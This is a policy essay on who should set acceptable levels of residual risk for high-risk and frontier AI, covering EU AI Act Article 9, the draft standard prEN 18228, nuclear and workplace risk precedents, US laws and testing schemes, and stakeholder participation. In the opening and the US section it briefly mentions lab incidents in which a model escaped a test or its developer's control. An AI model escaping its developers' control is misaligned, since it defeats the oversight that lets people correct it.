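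*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The difficulty is whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. The Code is clearer because its signatories promise to manage risk during development as well as after release, but a voluntary code can't extend the Commission's legal powers.

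As of early December 2026, the AI Office was not publicly known to have told any company that its tiers were too high or its safety margin too small. It may have done so in the dialogues, which are not public. The requests could also lead to such a challenge, because a company that explains its safeguards may have to explain why it thought them sufficient.

The AI Office would first have to work out what each company's criteria mean. GovAI finds that providers' tests for biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules using definitions that providers partly write themselves, and that companies don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them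 visible without requiring companies to choose differently. She somewhat overstates the secrecy, at least for signatories. Their Model Reports have to explain the decision to proceed, and they must keep track of other key decisions in case the AI Office asks, though the public can't see most of this.

If the AI Office concludes that a company's tier is too lenient, it can require more safeguards for the model without first setting its own tier. It would then have to explain why the remaining risk was too high, with no fixed level to cite.

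## The case for public authorities setting the level

The AI Office has no set level of acceptable residual risk, and there is a good case that a public body should set one. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that the European Commission once called judging the acceptable level of risk for society "an eminently political responsibility".

### Risk to others as a political choice

People who take a risk only for themselves don't usually need anyone's approval. But the applicants in the screening example did not choose the tool and can avoid the risk only by not applying, while the employer gets most of the benefit. If one supplier limits wrongful rejections to 2.5% of qualified applicants and another to 10%, a qualified applicant's risk of being wrongly rejected depends on which supplier the employer picked.

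Democracies usually settle conflicts like this through legislation, or through agencies that legislators create. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of speed limits. A lower limit saves lives but makes driving less useful, so the law doesn't require everyone to drive at five kilometres an hour. Car makers know the most about how their cars behave in a crash, so a legislature should listen to them, but that knowledge doesn't entitle them to set the limit outside a school.

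A public authority can apply the same level to every competitor, so a careful company needn't lose customers to a careless one. People who think the level is wrong can vote against the government that set it or challenge it in court, whereas those affected by a company's software can't vote out the company's managers.

This argument is about who is entitled to decide, so it doesn't depend on officials choosing wisely, and they might well set a level that is too strict or too lenient. But the argument does depend on the authority answering to the public, and authorities vary greatly in how much they do. The authority may be an elected parliament, or it may be an official few voters could name, working from a document the public can't read.

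### Figures from nuclear power and the workplace

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five members the president appoints with the Senate's consent, adopted safety goals for nuclear power plants in 1986. Two figures show whether the country's plants meet them, as NRC staff restate them:

- For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all the other accidents that Americans generally face.
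- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

The NRC took the risk of death from other accidents to be about 500 per million people a year, so its goal was for reactor accidents to add no more than a thousandth of that, or 0.5 per million. The comparison makes the goal easy to explain, but if other accidents became twice as common, a reactor could be twice as dangerous and still meet the goal.

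Public authorities can answer the objection that they lack expertise partly by collecting outside proposals, as the NRC did. An NRC history of the goals lists early proposals from the agency's expert advisory committee, two industry research and lobbying bodies, and the reactor company General Atomic. Industry contributed knowledge and even draft goals, but the commissioners decided. An AI regulator would need staff who could recognise a self-serving proposal. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that a government can hire such people.

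NRC staff write that the policy statement containing the goals "was not a regulation", although it influenced later decisions, including how the agency judges whether to require improvements at existing plants.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its own limits for nuclear power stations in 1988, after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor recommended that it do so. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to other industries. The agency sorts risks into three regions, with these boundaries for a person's risk of death in a year:

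| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Between the two boundaries, a risk is tolerable only if the employer has made it as low as reasonably practicable. Above the upper boundary, the activity normally has to change or stop, whatever its benefits. Article 9 of the AI Act has no such upper boundary. A provider that only had to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable could keep a very dangerous system on the market if every further safeguard was expensive enough.

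HSE also distinguishes between "tolerable" and "acceptable" risk, which Guide 51 treats as synonyms. HSE calls a risk tolerable if society as a whole is willing to live with it to secure certain benefits, provided someone is controlling it properly. Individuals may still find it unacceptable. Calling the risk to a rejected applicant "tolerable" seems more honest, because the applicant may never agree that it was acceptable.

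HSE's officials set these figures after consulting on them. They published a discussion document in May 1999, received more than 150 responses, most of them favourable, and revised the text. Few British workers can have taken part, but any worker could read the figures and the reasons for them.

These precedents support a public authority's right to set a level, but they are weaker evidence that it could set one for a hiring tool. HSE proposed numbers only for very limited kinds of risk, such as the risk of death. Deaths are easy to count, and most people agree that they are bad. HSE had no figure for discrimination, and whether anyone could produce one is a separate dispute.

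A published figure can also be used in ways the regulator didn't intend. HSE wrote the document to explain its own decisions, and warned companies copying its approach to allow for their different circumstances. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, reports that industry now uses the document widely when judging risk. If a regulator announced that AI hiring tools must never wrongly reject more than 10% of qualified applicants, some companies would probably treat 10% as a target.

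Public authorities can also be slow to set limits. Brightmine's *Rethinking the limits* reports that British regulators had the resources to set only 10 to 20 limits a year on workers' exposure to chemicals. They had set just over 500, while companies in the European market sold about 30,000 substances in volumes of more than a tonne. Even at 20 a year, covering the rest would have taken nearly 1,500 years.

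AI systems change faster than chemicals, so a regulator that tried to set a level for every use would fail. It could start with a few common and harmful uses, such as hiring and credit, and leave the rest to a general process. Standards committees aren't necessarily faster than regulators. JTC 21 is late with prEN 18228 even though the draft has no levels to negotiate.

### How Article 9 reached its final wording

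The EU's legislators had a chance to settle some of this when they negotiated the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal already required residual risk to be "judged acceptable". It also required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a test Fraser and Bello y Villarino objected to, drawing largely on experience with medical devices.

A provider can always add one more safeguard, so the rule has no stopping point if read literally. The Commission copied much of the wording from EU medical device law but left out the exception for safeguards that would worsen the benefit-risk balance, which suggested it wanted a narrow reading.

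In 2010 the Commission had already objected to letting medical device makers consider cost when deciding how far to reduce risk. The organisations that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop, and some consultants advised clients to keep their cost analysis in a separate document. Manufacturers were evidently still weighing costs, but an inspector reading the main file would no longer see how.

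In practice, assessors came to accept state-of-the-art safeguards as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same for AI, and thought "state of the art" would come to mean whatever the largest technology companies did. They noted Google's 2023 announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, which it made because it feared losing ground to OpenAI. The apparently strict rule would therefore have let industry set the level for commercial reasons.

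This is their best argument, and it applies to prEN 18228 too. They concede that the strict wording had some value as a signal. A company that knows the regulator expects every possible safeguard may be slower to choose the cheaper option when in doubt.

The European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred, would have added reasonableness and brought other people into the judgment. Some of the amendments reached the final Act:

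| Parliament's amendment | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Residual risk is "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | Article 9(5) has "judged to be acceptable", without "reasonably" |
| Providers reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" | Article 9(5) has almost the same words |
| Providers involve experts and external stakeholders when relevant | Only recital 65, in the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions this |
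| Safeguards are "appropriate and targeted" | Article 9(2) has the same words |
| Providers weigh safeguards against the system's benefits and goals | Article 9 has no such requirement |
| The Commission issues guidance on high-risk systems, with help from an AI Office | Article 96 requires guidelines on the high-risk requirements, but not specifically on acceptable risk |

The final text of Article 9 is an awkward mixture that gives some support both to a provider that wants to argue about cost and to an official who thinks cost is irrelevant. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had thought "as far as technically feasible" workable only if the references to reasonableness elsewhere in the article softened it. Legislators kept the phrase but dropped the most important of those references. They kept one from the Council, which represents the member states' governments. It appears in Article 9(3),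 which limits the whole article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

The removal of "reasonably" probably matters most in a dispute. With that word in the text, a court could have drawn on a long history of negligence cases to decide whether a company had reasonably judged a 10% error rate acceptable. A court could still read reasonableness into the final wording, but the Act does not require it to.

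Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested the British test of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable" as a compromise. Under some versions of this test, the greater the risk, the more a safeguard's cost must outweigh its benefit before a company may omit it. This would suit AI systems with a small chance of doing enormous harm. They also wanted a regulator with political legitimacy to write detailed guidance in partnership with civil society. They noted that even judges struggle to weigh one person's rights against another's convenience, so engineers should not have to do it without help.

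### What EU authorities decide

Public authorities still make many decisions about high-risk AI in the EU:

- The European Parliament and the Council ban some uses outright, including social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, AI that infers people's emotions at work. A ban sets the acceptable level at zero.
- They also wrote the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which the Commission can amend. The list determines which providers must judge their residual risk, but not how much of it they may accept.
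- The Commission writes the standardisation request, its formal order to CEN and CENELEC, and reviews each finished standard before citing it.
- If the Parliament or a member state formally objects to a cited standard, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, so the body that approved the standard also hears the complaint.
- Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt *common specifications*, which are detailed rules of its own. It can do so if, for example, the standards are late or don't sufficiently protect fundamental rights. A provider that follows them gains a presumption of conformity.

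Once a system is on sale, national authorities can also use Article 82 to require its provider to act if the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if it complies with the Act. For this purpose, EU law defines a product presenting a risk as one whose potential for harm goes beyond what is considered reasonable and acceptable. An official could use this power against a screening tool with a 10% error rate. But it isn't clear from the definition whose opinion of "acceptable" counts, so the official would have the same difficulty as the AI Office.

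The European Commission's clearest opportunity to set an acceptable level of risk, or to ask for one, was in its standardisation request. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) calls for standards that help ensure high-risk systems "do not pose unacceptable risks" to important public interests. Its two-paragraph section on risk management repeats the Act's definition of risk and asks for specifications that cover every element of Article 9, but does not ask for an acceptable level or a method of finding one.

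The Commission was more demanding about accuracy. It asked for standards that, where justified, provide ways to measure accuracy against "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of system. It also allowed standards to contain specifications for individual sectors. So it evidently thought a committee could write levels for some uses. The request would not prevent JTC 21 from including risk levels for hiring tools.

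The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, a month before prEN 18228 is due to be published. The Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request, and could ask for more when it does. But asking for more would mean further delay, and CEN and CENELEC can refuse a request.

Common specifications would be the most direct way for the European Commission to set a level without amending the Act. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not then planning any, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. It also mentioned issuing guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had recommended both common specifications and guidance.

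### Whether a standard without levels can pass review

The Commission told the Ombudsman that its own staff would review AI standards using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard's wording should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

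On a strict reading, prEN 18228 fails the first of these. If two providers can follow the same clauses and choose limits of 2.5% and 10% for the same kind of tool, the standard gives them a great deal of discretion over the limit. A requirement that managers adopt a policy on acceptable risk also concerns the company more than the product.

But a choice isn't arbitrary merely because someone else would have chosen differently, and the draft requires providers to have objective criteria. Another checklist item warns standards committees against interpreting legal requirements, and a committee that declared a 2.5% error rate acceptable would arguably be interpreting Article 9(5). The standardisation request also permits process-based specifications, which makes sense because Article 9 itself requires a risk management system.

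The Commission's decisions suggest it would be flexible. In October 2026 it cited EN 18286, although that is a quality management standard and so consists mostly of requirements for the company. In 2022 it also cited the European edition of ISO 14971 under the new medical device regulation, and that standard doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk either.

A standard that doesn't set acceptable risk levels can therefore probably be approved, but approval isn't a formality. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, they found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

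The Commission could also approve the process without approving the level. The request requires each standard to contain an annex identifying any legal requirements it covers only partly or not at all. The annex to prEN 18228 could state that following the standard does not show that a provider's chosen level is acceptable. A provider would then gain a presumption of conformity for its procedure but would have to defend its 10% to an official on the merits. This would be better than full coverage, and the Commission wouldn't have to invent a figure.

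### State laws in the United States

American states have defined the harms that AI companies must plan for, but have not set a limit on how likely those harms may be. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), deaths, injuries or damage count only if they arise from a single incident that happens in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

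The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least a billion dollars in damage or at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, compared with more than 50 in California's law. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

California's law leaves the acceptable level of risk to the company. The original New York bill went further on this point by barring large developers from releasing a model that would create an *unreasonable* risk of critical harm. A court could have enforced this standard against a company that thought its own risk acceptable, even though the bill set no numeric threshold.

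Congress may override some state AI laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June on a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily pre-empt certain state laws.

### The federal testing framework

The federal government began with a voluntary scheme. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

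A public authority sets this capability threshold, unlike those in the company frameworks. The threshold determines which models the government examines, not which are safe enough to release, so it isn't an acceptable level of risk. The order also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. An article on the legal website Just Security nevertheless called the tests a sturdy foundation for reviewing frontier models, because any mandatory system would need a way to measure when a model had become dangerous.

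Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had floated licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the tech industry and other parts of the White House pushed back. Another Just Security article argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a system without support from an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

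The scheme soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it broadly.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because every developer has now seen what may happen to a company that doesn't cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June, from the other side of American politics. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, repeated the description in *The Many Open Questions* (2026),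 published on Lawfare in October.

If they are right, a public authority in the United States now decides whether the most capable models are safe enough to release. But the arrangement lacks most of what makes the case for public authorities persuasive. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August and had not published it a month later. In mid-October, Conner still listed as open questions which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

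Some of this secrecy is defensible. If the government published its hacking tests, companies could train models to pass or fail them, and attackers might learn from them. But this doesn't explain why the rules of the review also have to be secret. The NRC and HSE published their levels for industries in which sabotage was also a danger.

Secrecy also gives some companies an advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. The plan exempts lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption may spare many of the developers who haven't seen the rules, but they can't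 check whether it covers them.

Political pressure is the more serious objection. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warned on the day of the order that the review could slow innovation and give future administrations too much leverage over developers. Conner's article for the Center describes two hypothetical abuses. The government could give one political party early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other, or it could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president had invested. The article accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But an outsider couldn't tell a legitimate decision from an abuse without knowing the standard that officials had applied.

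A company's judgment also lacks these protections, so the objection supports constraining the authority but only weakly supports leaving the decision with companies. The Center wants Congress to write the rules, require the government to disclose any restriction on a model, and give companies access to the courts. Congress might also be able to override a decision.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would have NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would publish the levels within six months. This approach is based on how the Energy Department categorises nuclear hazards and how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

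Requiring safeguards would probably be easier than setting a figure like HSE's, because officials wouldn't have to agree on an acceptable number of deaths. They would still be making that judgment indirectly, by accepting whatever risk remained after the required safeguards. But they would make it in a published document, which a company could challenge and voters could hold against the government.

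## The case for giving affected people a say

The main reason to give the people who bear a risk their own say is that a government that sets the acceptable level of risk answers to all its voters, and the people harmed by one AI system may be a tiny minority of them. For example, the 1,000 qualified applicants whom the screening tool wrongly rejects each year are too few to swing an election.

### Fairness and knowledge

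One argument is fairness. When an employer screens job applicants with AI, the employer saves recruiters' time and the vendor earns a fee, but a wrongly rejected applicant gets nothing in return. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that some gap between what an AI system does and what people want is inevitable, but that the remaining risk is acceptable only if it is limited and justified. But an employer can justify that risk to its own managers without ever speaking to the applicants, who are the people it needs to convince.

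The other argument is that affected people know things developers don't. Equinet and ENNHRI (2024), European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, objected to leaving developers to identify which AI systems threaten people's rights, arguing that developers lack the expertise and have an incentive to play down the risks. They were discussing which systems the AI Act should class as high-risk, but residual risk raises the same problem. A company that screens job applicants with AI can measure wrongful rejections only for the groups it thought to record. An applicant who spent two years in cancer treatment knows why her CV has a gap and why she might not want to explain it to a machine.

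These arguments support different arrangements. If affected people should have a say because of what they know, the company can consult them and then decide. If they are entitled to share in the decision because they bear the risk, consulting them isn't enough, since the company could hear every objection and still accept the same 1,000 errors.

For the screening tool, *consultation* might mean surveying 200 applicants before the company writes its risk acceptability criteria. *Representation* would let someone who speaks for applicants join the meetings where the company writes the criteria, and see the drafts and test results. With a *vote*, that person could help block a limit of 10%. Guidance for developers often describes consultation, the weakest of these arrangements, in words that suggest a stronger one. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation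 Models* (2025) calls for communities to be "meaningfully involved throughout the AI lifecycle", but the opportunities it describes are for giving feedback and reporting problems, which are forms of consultation.

### A seat without a vote

European standardisation gives stakeholders representation through four organisations that EU law recognises and the EU helps to fund. The figures below are yearly averages from the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman.

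| Organisation | Speaks for | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group; co-chairs the task group on inclusiveness |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Follows the work but seldom joins technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness |
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group that drafts prEN 18228 |

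The money has to cover every kind of product. ANEC's *List of comments 2026* (2026), which covers the period up to about mid-February, has 29 entries on child safety, including some on football goals and inflatable play equipment, and seven on digital matters.

The four organisations can join any CEN or CENELEC committee without applying, according to ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025). They sit as observers in the main committees and as experts with equal rights in the working groups, which draft the standards. They can also give a formal opinion on a draft at its public enquiry or final vote, but only the national standards bodies vote.

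National bodies stopped the first version of prEN 18286, the quality management draft, by withholding their votes, but an unfavourable opinion cannot stop a draft by itself. ANEC gave several such opinions in February 2026, on draft standards for tumble dryers, vaporisers and other appliances. They put the consumer view on record, and a national body might be embarrassed to ignore it, though it is free to do so.

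SBS holds the most important post of the four because it convenes the working group responsible for the risk management standard. But a convenor mostly steers a group towards agreement, and small firms aren't necessarily on the applicants' side, since the company that makes the screening tool may be one. The other organisations don't clearly represent the applicants either. Applicants aren't consumers of the tool, because the employer buys it, and those who are out of work may not belong to a union.

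### What the organisations say holds them back

ECOS's report, which ANEC, ETUC, SBS, CEN and CENELEC supported, lists cost as the first obstacle to taking part in standards work. A company can treat the expense of sending an engineer to meetings as an investment, because the standard will affect what it sells, but a consumer group or union sells nothing and can take part only if somebody funds it. The European Commission adds that the work takes years and that many groups lack people with the right skills. It says EU funding offsets most of the costs.

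The obstacles are greater at ISO and IEC, where the European rights don't apply. An organisation has to ask each committee separately for *liaison status*, which allows it to comment but not vote. The committee's national members decide on the request, and they have no deadline. Some committees have turned down ECOS, ETUC and SBS. By ISO's count, consumer interests make up less than 1% of the stakeholders recorded in its technical work.

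This directly affects hiring tools. CEN-CENELEC's *Proposal for an ISO standard on AI in Human Resource Management* reports that ISO's committee on human resources considered a project on AI, which ETUC opposed. ETUC pointed out that the committee didn't have to follow the AI Act and might set weaker requirements than JTC 21, and that these weaker requirements could reach Europe if CEN adopted the standard.

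The most promising way for societal groups to get around their missing vote is to work through the national standards bodies, which have one. But ECOS reports that only 57% of these bodies give small firms and societal groups permanent places in their governing or advisory bodies, and 27% have no such arrangement. ANEC has started training people to take part at the national level. According to ETUC, ANEC's AI task force had nine members from eight countries in 2025, and they were preparing to join the national committees that follow JTC 21. A charitable fund, not the EU, paid for it.

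Members of the public can also comment during a public enquiry without joining anything. According to CEN, 31 national standards bodies, about nine in ten, have websites for this. This gives a union branch or a disability group a real opportunity, but commenters have to find the draft, understand its 71 pages and meet a national deadline. The national body then decides what to do with each comment.

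### Rights groups and the Fundamental Rights Agency

Other civil society groups take part in JTC 21 without the four organisations' special status. The European Commission names Equinet, the children's online rights group 5Rights, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit that examines algorithms for bias. Equinet describes itself as the only organisation with dedicated legal expertise on equality and an independent seat on the committee. In the case of the screening tool, an equality lawyer could explain that halving the number of women rejected over career gaps doesn't make the remaining rejections lawful.

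The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that far more rights organisations were involved in AI standards than in standards for other product safety laws. This is a low bar, because standards for other products seldom raise questions about discrimination. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed experts about the process, and most described the barriers to civil society participation as prohibitive.

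In January 2026 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) announced a memorandum of understanding with CEN and CENELEC, under which it will contribute research and expertise to JTC 21. The terms are modest and give FRA no vote. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA* (2026) describes advice, discussions and written contributions over an initial three years, with a review each year.

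The agreement also came late for the risk standard, because JTC 21 had finished the text of prEN 18228 in December 2025. FRA can still help with the comments from the public enquiry or with a second edition. But knowing about rights is different from having experienced a harm. According to ETUC, FRA based its recent report on high-risk AI on interviews with providers, deployers and experts, so even this agency heard mostly from people who build, use or study the systems.

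### Whether anyone has changed the rules on acceptability

There is no well-documented case of one of these bodies changing how prEN 18228 treats acceptable risk, though they did try to influence the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC's task force on AI standards met on 13 June 2025 to review the draft and sent the working group joint comments. According to the article, ETUC aimed to reflect workers' needs and keep strong safeguards, but the article doesn't list the changes ETUC requested.

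In early 2026, the consumer body ANEC commented on a change to the scope of the draft standard prEN 18228. The change mattered because the new scope no longer mentions methods for judging whether safeguards are enough. The scope in the May 2026 draft also omits the "explicit considerations of the needs for vulnerable people" that ETUC described in February. ANEC lists only the title of its comments, so it isn't clear whether it objected, and it may have supported some of the change. The new scope also makes clear that the standard isn't for managing risks to organisations, which a consumer body would presumably welcome.

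The draft's definition of a vulnerable group looks more like a success. It includes people who belong to such a group only temporarily. ANEC (2021) expressed the same idea when the AI Act was still a proposal, arguing that anyone can be vulnerable at some point in life. ANEC may deserve some credit, though the idea is common and others on the committee could have suggested it. The definition helps a provider identify whom to consider, but it doesn't set how many wrongful rejections to allow.

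The clearest loss was the delay to a catalogue of AI risks. ETUC reported in December 2025 that JTC 21 had set aside contributions to the catalogue to finish the main standard faster, and that work on the catalogue would start in 2026. Applicants' knowledge would be most useful there, because every provider could learn from the catalogue about harms that one company might miss. Because of the delay, providers may write their first criteria without it.

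Outsiders can't trace much more than this because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* raised this practice with the Commission in April 2026. The organisations representing affected people may have won arguments that nobody outside the committee has heard about. But confidentiality makes them weaker representatives, because an applicant can't check what anyone said on her behalf.

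### The employer's assessment under Article 27

Some deployers must consider affected people before they use a high-risk system. Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires them to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

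A public hospital would therefore have to assess the screening tool before using it to hire nurses, but a supermarket chain wouldn't. A bank would have to assess its credit-scoring system but not its hiring tool. Most applicants the tool screens would be applying to employers that Article 27 doesn't cover.

The hospital has to describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often, which groups the tool is likely to affect, and what specific harms they may suffer. It also has to set out how people will oversee the tool and what the hospital will do if the harms occur, including how applicants can complain. It then sends the results to the national authority. The document should cover applicants with career gaps, but the hospital does not have to speak to them. The Act only suggests, in a recital, that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups.

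The assessment can't stop a deployment by itself, because Article 27 sets no level of acceptable risk and the hospital doesn't need the authority's approval. But a bad result could trigger Article 26, under which a deployer must suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authority if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's rights. If the hospital writes down that the tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants with career gaps, it will find it harder to argue later that it had no such reason. Unfortunately, this also gives the hospital a motive to write something vaguer.

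The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a more ambitious guide in December 2025. According to ETUC's summary, the assessment should be a decision point before deployment, and affected people or their proxies should help judge how severe and how likely the harms are. A hospital that followed this advice would involve applicants in assessing the risk but would still decide for itself whether to go ahead.

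The European Parliament's version of the Act would have required employers to consult workers and their unions before introducing AI at work, according to ETUC's *AI*. The final law obliges employers only to inform them, and industriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing unions, complained that consultation had been "relegated to a recital". ETUC cites an OECD finding that workers are more likely to report good effects from AI where their employer consulted them through a union. This supports consultation, but employers who consult may also be better employers in other ways. Even the stronger duty would mostly not have covered job applicants, who don't work for the employer yet.

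### What frontier companies have tried

The safety frameworks of frontier AI companies give the public no vote on releases. Some of these companies have consulted the public on other matters, which shows that large-scale consultation is possible.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how participants proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals online, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles and trained a model on it. About half of the public's list overlapped with the company's own, but the public put more weight on accessibility for people with disabilities, for example. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list and did about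 as well on tests of language and mathematics.

OpenAI took a similar step in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It then changed some of the Model Spec's wording.

Public input had some effect in both cases, but participants were choosing how a chatbot should talk, not how much risk of a biological attack to accept. Neither exercise covered capability thresholds. The companies also chose the questions and decided which answers to use.

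Researchers can ask people about risk levels directly. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people about traffic risks of different frequencies. Some respondents judged risks from self-driving vehicles and others risks from human drivers. By comparing how many people accepted each risk, the researchers estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. Half the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

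The two answers match the distinction Britain's Health and Safety Executive draws between a risk that people tolerate and one they broadly accept, and they show that a survey's result depends heavily on which one it measures. Human recruiters wrongly reject 1,500 people a year. If the screening tool had to be four times as good, its limit would be 375 wrongful rejections a year, and if it had to be a hundred times as good, the limit would be 15. The company's figure of 1,000 exceeds both limits, although applicants might be less demanding about a lost job application than about a fatal crash.

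Surveys about the most capable AI have produced less usable answers. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This is a clear sign of public caution, but respondents didn't have to say what chance of disaster would still count as "proven safe", and a company needs a figure like that to set a threshold. None of the five company frameworks compared earlier derives its thresholds from a survey of the public.

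### Objections and replies

Organisations that speak for affected people may not represent them. Applicants didn't elect ANEC or ETUC, and one applicant's interests may conflict with another's. If recruiters have time to reread only 10,000 applications, people with career gaps and people with foreign qualifications might each want theirs reread first. A randomly chosen panel of applicants would be fairer in this respect than a standing organisation, as Anthropic's exercise suggests. But a standing organisation can follow a draft for years, after a panel would have disbanded, and notice if a sentence is removed. A company could use a panel to judge the level of risk and an organisation to check that the company keeps to it.

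Affected people may ask for too much because they don't pay for safeguards. An applicant has little reason to care how many hours recruiters spend rereading applications. This is a good argument against giving applicants a veto, but a weaker one against giving them one vote among several, because the company has the opposite bias and currently decides alone. A panel could also consider delays that safeguards cause for applicants. If rereading another 15,000 applications prevents 500 wrongful rejections but makes everyone wait two more weeks for an answer, applicants are better placed than the company to decide whether the wait is worth it.

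Judging a level of risk takes less expertise than writing a test for it. Someone who has never trained a model can understand that a tool turns away one qualified person in twenty. Drafting a standard is a technical burden, and JTC 21's experts handled more than 400 requests to reconsider decisions on the risk management draft alone. But experts can explain the technical parts to outsiders. In April 2025, for example, the draft's editors presented its structure to invited civil society groups at an online workshop, according to ETUC. The invitation list was selective, which limits how much the workshop can count as public participation.

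The objection that committees take most seriously is delay, since the standards are already late. More participants would mean more comments to resolve, so some delay is likely. But ETUC reported that when Commission officials explained the existing delays to JTC 21 in November 2025, they mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. A company that consulted a panel while its engineers were still testing the tool would lose much less time than a committee that reopened a finished draft.

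Some of the strongest doubts come from the affected people's own side. An article in Social Europe's *Democracy must set the standard* argues that standards on AI at work can crowd out collective bargaining and leave decisions about people's lives to management. The EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, likewise insists that standards must not regulate workers' rights or working conditions. ANEC even gave a 2025 webinar the subtitle *Can we even standardise Fundamental Rights?*

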